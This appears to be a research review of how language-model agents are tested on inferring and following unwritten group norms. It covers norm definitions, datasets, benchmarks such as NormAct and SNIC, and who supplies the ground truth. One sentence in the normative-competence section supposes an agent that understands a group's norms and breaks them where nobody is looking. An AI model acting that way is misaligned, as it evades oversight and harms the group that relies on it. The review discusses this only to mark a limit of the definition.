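# Measuring whether language-model agents infer and follow unwritten community norms

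## What an unwritten norm is and what a test of it must show

An unwritten norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group hold one another to although nobody has written it down. Offices, families, sports clubs and internet forums all have such norms, and newcomers have to learn them from what others do and how they react to mistakes. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a new care home employee who has to learn where she can walk in the common room without disturbing the residents, when somebody may change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. Most people in her position learn these norms reasonably quickly.

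Language-model agents are now in a similar position. A language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on large amounts of it. An agent is a language model that acts over several steps, by posting, editing, moving or using tools, instead of answering a single question. Agents take part in group chats, forums, wikis and software projects, each with local norms that an outsider could not know in advance. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether agents can infer these norms from context and act on them. Such a test must define what counts as a norm, because a newcomer also sees much regular behaviour that nobody requires.

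### Norms, conventions, written rules and habits

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a paper on robots by researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science, defines a norm as an instruction that enough members of a community follow and that enough of them demand others follow too. This demand distinguishes a norm from a widespread preference. Many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, so this is only a preference. Queuing to buy coffee is a norm because people also demand that everyone else queue.

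The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri finds the same difference in people's expectations. On her account, as summarised in a review of her book *Norms in the Wild*, norms are rules that people prefer to follow provided that they expect certain things of others. A social norm in Bicchieri's sense needs both empirical expectations, about what other people do, and normative expectations, about what other people think one ought to do. A personal habit doesn't depend on these expectations, since someone who always takes the stairs would keep taking them if everybody else switched to the lift.

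Conventions lie in between. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, define a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Their test is whether a person's behaviour would change to match if their memories of others doing one thing were replaced with memories of others doing something else. People follow a convention because others do, whether or not anyone punishes departures. Leibo and colleagues call the behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning also encourages it. They reserve "normative" for patterns that hold among large numbers of people who are mostly strangers, so a family's way of celebrating birthdays would not qualify. Researchers who run experiments with agents use the term more loosely and apply it to a single chat or a handful of simulated agents.

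Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, modelled a society without central enforcement and showed that collective punishment by its ordinary members can deter wrongful behaviour. Their model starts from a classification of behaviour as acceptable or not that the whole group shares. The group needs to share it because punishing somebody takes effort and achieves little unless others punish the same things. The punishments can be mild, and they mention withdrawing cooperation and damaging a reputation. On a forum, punishments range from silence or a downvote to the removal of a post or a ban. A "sanction" is any reaction of this kind that leaves someone worse off for a breach. A norm is then a group's shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, maintained by the group's reactions to breaches.

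A community's written rules may include some that its members don't follow and omit norms that they do. A forum may list "no off-topic posts" among its rules while its members answer off-topic posts for years. The same forum may ignore everyone who asks for help without saying what they have already tried, though no page mentions this expectation. Some unwritten norms are still easy to state. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit norms, which people recognise case by case but cannot formulate, such as how close to stand in conversation. A care-home worker could easily tell a new colleague who controls the television, but would probably struggle to give the correct conversational distance.

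Whether sanctions belong in the definition is disputed. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* argues that they don't, because a community could still have a norm if everyone followed it so faithfully that nobody was ever sanctioned. This objection is fair, but a definition can answer it by counting the reactions that would follow a violation. Newcomers face a more practical problem, because a prohibition that everyone obeys leaves no behaviour to observe, people rarely praise each other for ordinary compliance, and disapproval becomes rarer the better a community behaves. There are other clues, since people perform required behaviour more uniformly (customers at an ice-cream stand vary less in how they queue than in how they eat) and put up with inconvenience to do it. But these clues only make a norm more likely, and an open rebuke would be much better evidence.

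Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that everyday sanctions such as silence, avoidance and exclusion often don't show which rule the offender broke. A newcomer learns that something was wrong but has to work out what it was.

### Why groups enforce arbitrary norms, and why testers use them

Some norms have an obvious use. A group has more food, for example, if everyone who eats also helps to find it. Other norms could easily have been different. Leibo and colleagues attribute handshakes, eating with the right hand and wearing black at funerals to historical accident. A norm with no practical point is called an arbitrary norm or, in much of the literature, a "silly rule". Communities have taken such rules seriously enough to go to war over small differences in ritual.

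This is partly because enforcement works the same way whatever the rule. If people expect everyone else to shun those who leave their heads bare, it makes sense for them to cover their own heads and join in the shunning. Philosophers therefore describe norms as equilibria, arrangements that nobody gains by abandoning alone and that rest on self-fulfilling expectations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, norms do not usually arise because they are useful, and many persist although they are inefficient and even widely unpopular.

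In the talk *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar and economist behind the 2012 model, says that arbitrary norms have no direct effect on welfare but do a lot to maintain a group's normative structure (Hadfield, 2025). She credits this result to earlier papers with colleagues. A plausible explanation is that these norms come up often. Members of a village may go years without seeing a theft, but they see greetings every day, and each botched greeting lets them learn, with little at stake, whether the village still enforces its rules.

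Arbitrary norms also make it easier to tell whether a language model learned a norm during a test or in training. Models are trained on a lot of human advice about manners, so one that shares its food in a simulated village may have learned to do so from the village or from that advice. Suppose the village instead requires everyone to take two steps to the left before sitting down. A model that does this reliably has probably learned it from the village, because training is very unlikely to have taught it. Li and colleagues and Wynn and colleagues both use invented norms for this reason. In their experiments, the agent under test is the newcomer, which enters a group without knowing its norm, and the other members are background agents, which react to breaches.

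Testing with arbitrary norms removes one kind of evidence that a newcomer could otherwise use. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* lists four kinds of evidence for a norm: explicit instruction, patterns of behaviour, approval or disapproval, and the consequences of behaviour. If people regularly do something that burdens them and benefits others, they are probably following a norm. The two steps to the left benefit nobody, so the newcomer lacks the kind of clue that the care-home worker has when she sees a resident stumble over a badly placed chair. Low scores on arbitrary norms may therefore understate how well a model would cope with norms whose purpose it could guess.

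### Two meanings of normative competence

In Hadfield's thought experiment, a person dropped into any community, at any point in time, could figure out what is acceptable there by watching, without a list of its norms. Such a list would be of limited use, since norms differ between groups, depend on context and leave many cases open. This general ability is called normative competence. According to Li and colleagues, Hadfield and her co-authors define an agent as normatively competent if it can detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that produced them, and adjust its later behaviour, including its own sanctioning of others.

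Each step can fail separately. An agent new to a chat may get no reply and assume the chat is quiet. It may recognise the silence as a rebuke but blame its spelling, when the problem was a missing greeting. Or it may correctly identify the missing greeting and still leave greetings out of later messages.

The definition also has a quantitative version, which compares the newcomer with an ideal agent across a range of groups with different norms. The ideal agent knows each group's norms from the start. Each agent's score is how well it achieves its own goals, minus the sanctions it receives. The newcomer is ε-competent for those groups if its score is within ε of the ideal agent's across that range. When breaking a rule is the only way to discover it, even the best learner loses some score by discovering it, so ε cannot be zero. An ε-competent agent may still behave badly, since it could understand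 a group's norms perfectly and use that knowledge to break them where nobody is looking.

The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) lab at Johns Hopkins University, where Hadfield also works, uses the same phrase differently. It studies the quality of moral and other normative reasoning. The lab's *Alignment is normative competence in action* names four properties to look for: sensitivity (noticing what matters in a situation), grounding (connecting reasons to features of the situation), justification (getting from reasons to a verdict) and coherence (judgements that fit together). The lab does not mainly check whether a model reaches the right verdict, because reasonable people disagree about verdicts.

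Arbitrary norms show how much these meanings differ. A model could reason well about why a greeting ritual has no moral weight but never notice that the group has stopped answering it. Another could pick up the ritual within minutes but have nothing sensible to say about a disputed insurance claim, one of the MINT lab's test areas. Experiments on whether agents learn local norms concern Hadfield's meaning, and their results, good or bad, are weak evidence about the other.

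### Whether copying can count as competence

Leibo and colleagues propose a theory of appropriateness in which people follow norms largely by completing familiar patterns. This theory makes it harder to treat copying as the opposite of understanding a norm.

They model a person as a network that continues patterns much as a language model continues text. The network combines an observation with relevant memories, then answers three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what would such a person do here? Its answer to the last question is the action. In their example, Alice, who is hungry and likes apples, sees an apple and a banana and eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden has a wider effect, because the network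 retrieves it in nearly every situation involving an apple. The model never needs a number for how much Alice values anything.

This model treats sanctions as information. If a person in some context is more likely to do *b* than *a*, a frown counts as a sanction when it reverses that order, from p(*b*) > p(*a*) to p(*b*) < p(*a*). The person need not be the target of the sanction. For example, someone who hears a friend call the prime minister's conduct inappropriate changes their idea of what prime ministers may do, even though the prime minister doesn't hear the remark. With enough repetition, a norm moves from memory into the network itself, and the person then follows it without thinking of it. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of expert bow makers among the Hadza, who hunt with these bows. The makers did not know some of the trade-offs in their own designs, and most explained their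 choices by saying, in effect, that this was how the Hadza did it.

The main argument for the theory is that it assumes less than rational-choice theories, among which Leibo and colleagues count Hadfield and Weingast's. Those theories need people to maximise something and a modeller to specify what it is, while pattern completion requires neither. The theory may not be simpler overall, since it starts from adults whose networks have already absorbed a culture and leaves largely open how they did so. Even if the theory is not right in full, people probably follow many of their norms by pattern completion, so a tester cannot fail an agent merely for copying and has to examine what the copying responds to.

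In the theory of appropriateness, an actor is sensitive to convention if its behaviour shifts when the precedents shift, and sensitive to sanctions if remembered disapproval of an act makes that act less likely. An agent that responds only to precedent will copy a group's norms along with everything else its members happen to do. Copying behaviour that the group does not require is called over-imitation, and Wynn and colleagues treat it as a sign of mimicry without competence. Their judgement is compatible with the theory if they are objecting to the agent's indifference to sanctions.

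### Five abilities that a test may measure

In an invented example, six people share a chat and end every message with a tilde. One member, Dana, also writes only in lowercase. Nobody answers a message that lacks the tilde, but capital letters have never bothered anyone. An agent joins the chat, and nobody explains anything to it.

| Ability | How a tester could measure it in this chat | What a pass leaves open |
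|---|---|---|
| Recalling a known norm | Ask whether one should return a greeting | Whether the agent can learn anything about this group |
| Inferring an unknown norm | Let the agent watch, then have it choose between the tilde, lowercase and both as the requirement | Whether it would have looked for a norm unprompted |
| Stating the norm | Ask for the group's norm in the agent's own words | Whether it acts on its answer |
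| Complying with the norm | Count the messages that end with a tilde | Whether it can tell the tilde from the lowercase |
| Carrying the norm to a new situation | Move the group to a new channel and a new subject | Whether it could learn a different norm |

An agent that imitates Dana in every respect complies perfectly with the norm. It signs each message with a tilde, the others answer, and it passes a test that counts tildes. But it would state the norm incorrectly, because it would include writing in lowercase. Another agent might describe the norm correctly when asked, then drop the tilde whenever a message runs long. The MINT Research Lab sees a similar gap in moral matters, between models that reason well when asked and models that notice what matters unprompted. An agent can also comply by copying the form of the latest message, until it has to write the first message in an empty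 channel.

Stating a norm is the usual evidence of having inferred it, but tests should not rely on this too heavily, because skilled people, such as the bow makers, often cannot say what guides them. Being able to state a norm is still useful. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* criticises several earlier learning methods for producing correct behaviour without representing the norm behind it. Such a learner cannot recognise when two norms conflict or explain its behaviour to someone surprised by it.

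None of the five covers enforcement. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* lists enforcement, along with representing and following norms, as something researchers study, and Hadfield's definition also includes it. In the chat, an agent would enforce the norm by leaving other members' unsigned messages unanswered.

What the agent sees matters as much as what the tester scores. If the newcomer happens to sign its first message and everyone else always signs, it never sees an unsigned message ignored, so it can't tell whether the tilde is a norm or only a convention. Somebody has to break the norm in view of the agent, which is why Li and colleagues include at least one background agent that does so in every learning episode. The agent also needs to see that signed messages usually get replies. If half of them go unanswered because people are at work, one ignored unsigned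 message is weak evidence of a norm.

A failed test can be ambiguous too. An agent that leaves out the tilde may never have inferred the norm, or it may have inferred it and lost track of it while writing. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues also test the model after telling it the norm. If the model signs every message with the tilde only when it has been told the norm, its difficulty is in inferring the norm. If it still omits the tilde after being told, the test has measured something other than whether it can learn the norm.

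## Social-norm datasets and what models already know

Researchers first collected norms that most people in a society share and tested models on those, and only later tested whether agents could pick up the norms of a particular group. Models now know many of the widely shared norms very well, which makes it harder to tell whether they have learned anything from a particular group.

### Social Chemistry 101

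*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collects 104,000 one-sentence situations, and researchers still compare newer datasets with it. About 62,000 of the situations are titles of posts on two Reddit forums where people confess things or ask whether they behaved badly. The rest come from short everyday stories and the headlines of an advice column. For each situation, crowd workers wrote one to five "rules of thumb", short judgements of an action such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

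A single situation could produce rules that supported different judgments. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules included that injuring people is unacceptable, that people should not steal, and that it is OK to want revenge. The workers had to write as if explaining the rules to a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense without its situation and be neither too vague nor too specific. For someone who hadn't tipped a cashier last Tuesday, "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague, a rule about last Tuesday was too specific, and a rule that people usually needn't tip cashiers in shops was good. The workers wrote 292,000 rules, averaging ten words each.

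Workers then split each rule into an action and a judgement and labelled it on 12 attributes. Some attributes tie the rule to its situation, such as which person in it should follow the rule. Others describe the expectation itself, such as how good or bad the action is, how many people would agree, whether it is legal, which moral concerns it touches (such as fairness or loyalty), and how much cultural pressure people feel about it. Workers also marked whether a rule concerned morality, social norms, advice or simply how things are, as in "It is nice to be tall". So not all 292,000 rules are norms in the sense of a classification that a group enforces. The cultural-pressure label comes closest to that sense, but it records what one worker felt, and nobody observed how a group reacted when someone broke a rule.

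Forbes and colleagues trained several language models on this material and tested them on situations not in the training set. In one task, the model wrote a rule for a new situation and chose the labels itself. In a harder one, it received the labels, such as "legal" and "strong pressure against", and had to write a rule that fitted them. Human judges rated the rules' relevance from 1 to 3. In the harder task, the best model, T5, averaged 2.77, while rules drawn at random averaged 1.20. Matching the labels was more difficult, and the largest version of GPT-2 scored 0.74 for legality but only 0.42 for cultural pressure, where 1 is perfect.

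These scores are out of date because the models are several generations old. GPT-2 could not produce anything resembling a rule of thumb until it had trained on the dataset. The rules also lack context. For example, the one about the blender doesn't include whether anyone is asleep nearby. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) added context by tying 155,000 norms to settings, roles and other circumstances, so that drinking coffee in a café is fine for a customer but not for a barista at work.

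### Predicting what people find appropriate

More recent models need no special training to judge everyday behaviour. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) compared four of them with individual people. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. There were also 555 human raters, all living in the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The models estimated the average rating that Americans would give, and the researchers averaged five estimates per scenario.

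A model's or person's error is the average distance between their answers and the mean human rating. People could give only whole numbers, so Strimling and colleagues repeated the comparison with the models' estimates rounded.

| Model | Average error, in points | People with a larger error | The same, with rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
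| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favours the models, because they estimated an average while the people gave their own ratings. Suppose that half of all raters give whistling in the park a 4 and the other half give it an 8. Every rater is two points away from the average of 6, even if they all know that opinion is divided, while a model that answers 6 makes no error. Strimling and colleagues reply that someone who rates appropriateness is mostly reporting a shared standard rather than a private taste, so each rating is a kind of estimate too. This is partly convincing, but they accept that a future study could give people and models the same task. Their results are strong evidence that models know average American opinion about everyday behaviour, but much weaker evidence that models know it better than people do.

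The models also tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. All four rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than the human raters did, and mumbling at the movies as less acceptable. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films often show people kissing in cinemas but rarely show the neighbours being annoyed, and that mumbling sounds rude in general but is the most considerate way to talk during a film. Three of the four rated reading in church too low, perhaps because they treated it as reading a private book, while people thought of hymns and scripture. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations are speculative. Whatever the cause, the shared errors make a second model a poor check on the first one's judgement of a norm.

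### Using a norm to understand a request

People also rely on norms to work out what others mean. Suppose somebody in a shared kitchen asks for a mug, and one mug is clean and two have old coffee in them. They probably want the clean one if they are about to have a drink, and a dirty one if they are washing up. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) presents SNIC (Situated Norms in Context), a test built from requests like this.

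In 120 written scenes, 210 people chose the object that the speaker meant. The object favoured by the norm got the most votes, or tied for the most, in 51 scenes. A program then varied the objects and settings in those 51 scenes to produce 9,000 questions, with 1,000 for each of seven norms and each of two conflicts between norms. One of the conflicts requires a model to deal with a hazard before dirty items.

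Twelve models answered under three conditions. In the first, they received only a description of the scene. The second added a version in formal logic that removed ambiguity about which object was which, and the third also added a list of the norms.

| What the model saw | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o-mini | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 57% | 43% | 45% |
| Description and logic | 60% | 51% | 44% |
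| Description, logic and norms | 99.6% | 94% | 71% |

For comparison, a model that picked a mug at random in the kitchen above would be right a third of the time. The formal logic made little difference on average, but the list of norms helped a great deal. Abrams and colleagues conclude that models don't know implicit norms well, although they can follow norms once they are given them.

The first half of this conclusion goes too far. GPT-4.1 almost certainly knows that people prefer to drink from clean mugs. The list may have given the model new knowledge, but it may also have shown the model which of several possible considerations decided the answer. In one of the scenes shown to people, for example, a cook asks for a spatula, and the spatulas differ in location, owner and cleanliness. SNIC cannot separate these two effects.

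The human answers also make the models' scores harder to interpret. Depending on the norm, only 31% to 65% of people's responses selected the expected object and nothing else. People could select several objects, so these figures are not directly comparable with the models' scores, but they suggest that many of the questions have no single obvious answer. The test is also weak evidence about the best current models, because ten of the twelve models tested were small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

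### Following a familiar norm that nobody mentions

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and scored their actions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each controlled a character in a simulated world. The model saw the scene from the character's viewpoint and chose from a fixed set of actions, such as walking to an object, picking it up or speaking to someone. In each of 550 scenes, across eleven kinds of task, the model received an everyday goal that it could reach with or without breaking a familiar norm. The instruction didn't mention the norm. For example, the model had to go to a rubbish bin across the road, with a crosswalk in view. If it crossed elsewhere, it reached the goal but failed on the norm.

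The agents reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. When the instruction added a broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", they followed the norm in 43.9% of trials. When it stated the exact rule, this rose to 63.8%. So the agents could often follow the norm when reminded, but seldom did so without a reminder.

Some tasks contributed more to this gap than others. Agents looking for a friend's ball in the friend's house kept out of other people's bedrooms in 0.7% of trials without a reminder, and in 71.3% when told the rule. After cleaning a floor, they never put the mop back unprompted, but did so half the time when told to. Some of the mop failures may have happened because the agent stopped early, not because it overlooked the norm. An episode ended once the model judged its task complete, and an agent that mopped the floor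 and stopped had done what the instruction asked. Early stopping doesn't explain the bedroom result, because the agent breaks that norm while still looking for the ball.

Zhao and colleagues then tested which kind of help worked best, using only Gemini 3 Pro. Without help, the model followed the norm in 21.6% of trials. Adding the five best-matching norms from NormBank raised this only to 24.5%. A written description of the relevant parts of the scene, such as several people already standing in a line, raised the rate to 67.1%, almost as high as the 70.4% the model reached when told the rule. They infer that the model has enough general knowledge of norms and mostly fails to identify which parts of the scene matter.

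This reading is reasonable, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Nobody checked whether the norms retrieved from NormBank were relevant to the scenes. Some of the descriptions also went beyond describing the scene. The one for the bedroom told the model to consider whether it should go in even though the door was open, which comes close to stating the norm.

Other work on moral judgement suggests the same thing. According to the MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, Kilov and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o outscored non-expert people on four of five measures when the test used standard ethical vignettes. But several models did significantly worse than people in new scenarios that mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Short vignettes usually omit irrelevant details, so they don't test whether a model can pick out the important facts, which an agent in a busy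 group chat would have to do.

### Why recall is not inference

Suppose an agent joins the group chat of a shared house and reads a month of messages. A tester then asks it whether the housemates would mind if somebody ran a blender at 5am. The agent says they would, and the housemates agree. This is little evidence that the agent learned the norm from the chat, because an agent that hadn't read the messages would probably have given the same answer. Social Chemistry 101 contains this rule, and models have been trained on plenty of other complaints about noisy neighbours.

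Now suppose the housemates are bakers who leave for work at half past five in the morning. The messages show them making smoothies at five without complaints, and several angry replies to someone who vacuumed at two in the afternoon, when everyone was asleep. The correct answer is now that nobody would mind the blender, and an agent that relies on its training gets this wrong.

In a hypothetical example, an agent that infers norms from messages answers correctly 90% of the time in both houses. An agent that only recalls common norms is right 90% of the time in the ordinary house and 10% of the time in the bakers' house. In the ordinary house, a correct answer is equally likely from either agent (0.9 / 0.9 = 1), so it doesn't help the tester tell them apart, and neither would the answers to a hundred similar questions. In the bakers' house, a correct answer is nine times as likely from the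 agent that infers norms (0.9 / 0.1 = 9).

Strimling and colleagues' scenarios involve no particular group. SNIC and NormAct require a model to use details of a scene, but the norms could have appeared in its training data. An agent could therefore score well on any of these tests without ever learning a local norm. Testing with arbitrary norms avoids this problem.

Low scores can be more informative. An agent that walks into a stranger's bedroom despite knowing that people object to this may well overlook a norm that it would first have to infer. It might do better in a real group, though, because an angry reply could serve as a reminder, which the unprompted trials in NormAct lacked.

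### Recall as a starting guess

One could argue that recalling common norms is most of what an agent needs, since they cover much of daily life and few shared houses keep unusual schedules. A newcomer also has to act before it has seen how anyone reacts, and following the common norm is usually the safest choice. Recall can also help an agent learn a local norm. If it already knows that people dislike being woken up, it only has to find out when these housemates sleep.

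This reply is right as long as the agent treats what it recalls as a guess. Suppose the agent starts out 95% sure that the house forbids blenders at 5am, which is odds of 19 to 1, and that a morning of blending without complaint is three times as likely in a house that allows it as in one that doesn't. If the mornings are independent, each quiet one divides the odds by three, so they fall from 19 to about 6.3, then 2.1, then 0.7. After the third, the agent should think it more likely than not that the house allows blenders. If it had treated the common norm as certain, no number of quiet mornings would have changed its estimate.

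The accuracy of the guess also depends on where the group lives. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5 and three newer models with a survey of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33, although they did better on kissing and flirting. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States; for the fourth, the United States was second closest. None reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

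Eriksson and colleagues cannot tell whether the models lack this knowledge or the prompts failed to elicit it. In either case, a model that predicts American opinion to within a point may still give an agent a poor starting guess about a group outside the United States, and the agent would need to abandon that guess more readily.

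## Whose judgement counts as the norm

A model scores well on a test of norms when its answers agree with the test's ground truth, which is somebody's judgement of what the norms are. Strimling and colleagues used the average rating of 555 people living in the United States, and the same models could have scored quite differently against 555 people from somewhere else. A score therefore means little unless we know who supplied the ground truth and how far those people agreed with one another.

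### The people behind Social Chemistry 101

Forbes and colleagues recruited 137 crowd workers to write and label their rules of thumb. Of the workers, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, 55% were women, and 39% were in their thirties, the largest age group. Almost all (94%) had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues therefore present the rules as judgements from the English-speaking cultures of North America.

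The choice of situations was selective too. About 60% of them came from the Reddit forums r/confessions and r/AmItheAsshole. People rarely use these forums to discuss minor breaches of manners, such as standing too close to someone in a queue, so the forums mostly contribute moral dilemmas and quarrels between people who know each other. Members of r/AmItheAsshole also vote on who was in the wrong, but Forbes and colleagues took the titles of the posts without the votes. The dataset therefore records crowd workers' judgements of each situation rather than the forum's.

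Most of the 292,000 rules also have labels from only one worker each, according to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The exception is a set of 400 rules that 50 workers each labelled, which let Forbes and colleagues check whether a worker's background affected the answers. Women, city dwellers and people in Democratic-leaning states expected slightly more people to agree with a rule, while age and social class made no detectable difference. For cultural pressure, the label closest to a norm, only the politics of the worker's state had an effect, and it was small.

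The workers still disagreed a great deal. Galarnyk and colleagues measured how consistently the workers estimated the share of people who would accept each of the 400 rules. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.03, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. Since background explains so little, most of this disagreement was probably between individuals. The disagreement is a difficulty for a dataset of norms because, on Bicchieri's account, a social norm depends on what people expect others to think, and these workers did not share such expectations.

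### Re-rating the rules with volunteers from other countries

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, asked whether people elsewhere would have given the same labels. They picked 300 situations from Social Chemistry 101, favouring controversial ones, and put them on LabintheWild, a website that runs experiments with unpaid volunteers. There, 612 volunteers gave 11,294 ratings of how acceptable the actions were, and in return saw how their answers compared with other people's and with an AI system's.

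For each demographic group, Santy and colleagues averaged the ratings of each situation and correlated these averages with the dataset's labels. A correlation of 1 means a group's averages rise and fall exactly with the labels, and 0 means they are unrelated. They also correlated each group's averages with GPT-4's answers.

| Where raters had lived longest | Ratings | Correlation with the dataset | Correlation with GPT-4 |
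|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The dataset also matched native English speakers (0.76) better than non-native speakers (0.62), and people with a college education (0.74) better than those who had been to a professional school (0.53). Among ethnic groups, white raters had the highest correlation (0.73) and Native Americans the lowest (0.59). The dataset matched non-binary people less well than men or women. The groups disagreed on some items. For example, men on average found "telling a woman what to do" okay, while women found it bad.

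Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset and the models align best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. "Western" is not quite accurate, since the dataset matched raters from Confucian countries better than raters from Protestant Europe. The comparison between countries also has a statistical problem. Averages for English-speaking countries draw on about 28 ratings per situation, so personal quirks mostly cancel out, but Latin America supplied only about one rating per situation, so its average is often a single person's opinion.

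A rough calculation shows that most of the gap in the table could arise without any cultural difference. Suppose that all groups hold identical views, that half of the variance in a single rating comes from personal quirks, and that the shared view correlates with the labels at 0.77. An average of *n* ratings would then correlate with the labels at 0.77 × √(*n*/(*n* + 1)), which is 0.76 for 28 ratings and 0.54 for one. The gap between native English speakers and others is harder to explain this way. The others supplied about seven ratings per situation, which should give a correlation of 0.72, well above the measured 0.62. These two groups probably do differ in their views, although the data provide little evidence about Latin America in particular.

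The closest later study is by Galarnyk and colleagues, who asked eleven models to estimate how many people would agree with each of the 400 rules, then compared the estimates with the most common answer in each demographic group of the original workers. Nine models came closest to people under 30, and all eleven came closest to people who had never married and had no children. Eight came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year, while the other three, including GPT-4o, came closest to people earning under $30,000.

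The result for age agrees with the earlier one but supports it only weakly. All the workers lived in the United States, only 26 of them were under 30, and Galarnyk and colleagues report no test of whether the differences between groups exceed chance. The prompt also made a large difference. On rules from r/confessions, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 1.7 steps away from the workers' usual answer on a five-step scale, but only 0.6 steps away when the prompt explained the answer options in a table. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may not share their preferences.

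### What a majority label hides

Researchers often settle disagreement by taking the majority's answer as the label. Suppose 80 people from group A and 20 from group B rate an act, and 80% of group A and 20% of group B approve of it. This gives 64 approvals from A and 4 from B, so the act has 68% approval and the label is "acceptable".

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 80 | 20 | 100 |
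| Approve | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Disapprove | 16 | 16 | 32 |

A model that answers "acceptable" matches the label but contradicts 16 of the 20 people in group B. In group A, only 16 of 80 people disapprove. An average over everyone hides this difference between the groups.

The label also depends on which raters are recruited. If more than half of the raters had come from group B, the majority would have disapproved. If a single random rater had supplied the label, as happened for most of Social Chemistry 101, it would have been "unacceptable" 32% of the time.

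In the example, raters disagree because A and B have different norms, and a thousand raters from each group would only establish that difference more precisely. Testers sometimes treat such disagreement as error and try to remove it with more raters or clearer instructions, which is sensible when someone has misread the question. But when the groups' norms differ, an agent needs to know this so that it can find out which group it is in.

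### Moderators who overrule one another

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether the problem disappears within a single community. It studies volunteer moderators on Reddit, who approve or remove what other people post in their forum. The data are five years of logs, ending in November 2022, from 24 forums that had chosen to publish them. Most of these forums deal with politics or other controversial subjects. The logs contain 4.3 million approvals and removals by 783 people and 67 bots. A case is disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same comment.

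Disputed cases account for 13.5% of the actions, which Alipour and colleagues describe as one case in seven. The share of comments is lower because each disputed comment involves at least two actions, so disputes affected at most about 8% of the 3.7 million comments.

Most disputes also had little to do with norms. In 87% of them, a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, usually by restoring a comment that the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren", part of a filter for a banned topic. A moderator who restores such a comment is correcting a crude filter, since probably no human in the forum thought "entrenched" was unacceptable. Only 8% of disputes began and ended with a human. (The paper also puts the share of disputed cases involving only humans at 54%, which does not fit this breakdown.) Based on the 8% figure,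 human moderators openly contradicted each other on fewer than one comment in a hundred.

The disagreement recorded in the logs is a minimum, because a second moderator seldom reviewed the same comment. The logs contain fewer than 1.2 actions per comment, so for most comments nobody knows whether another moderator would have decided differently. To measure disagreement properly, researchers would need several moderators to judge the same comments independently.

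The logs reveal more about what moderators dispute. Where moderators gave a reason, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (users of another forum arriving to disrupt a discussion) were also more common among disputed cases. Breaches of formatting rules were mostly undisputed. This is plausible, since anyone can check whether a title is too long, while trolling depends on what the writer intended. A newcomer to such a forum could learn the formatting rules from a few removals but might see two moderators react to the same joke in opposite ways.

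Alipour and colleagues then asked six language models whether to approve or remove comments from a balanced sample of 24,000. Each input contained the comment and the forum's name, description and written rules. They treated the last action in the log as the correct answer. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on comments that only humans had moderated and on which they had agreed, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. It scored 0.59 where humans had disagreed with a bot and 0.51 where they had disagreed with each other.

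The last score looks bad, but moderators who know their forums well could score even lower. When one moderator approves a comment and another then removes it, the first moderator's answer is wrong by definition, so the first moderators in such two-step disputes would score zero. On average, the moderator who reversed a decision had served 51 days longer than the one who made it. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. It could equally show that senior moderators have more authority, in which case the ground truth is the view of whoever has the power to enforce it.

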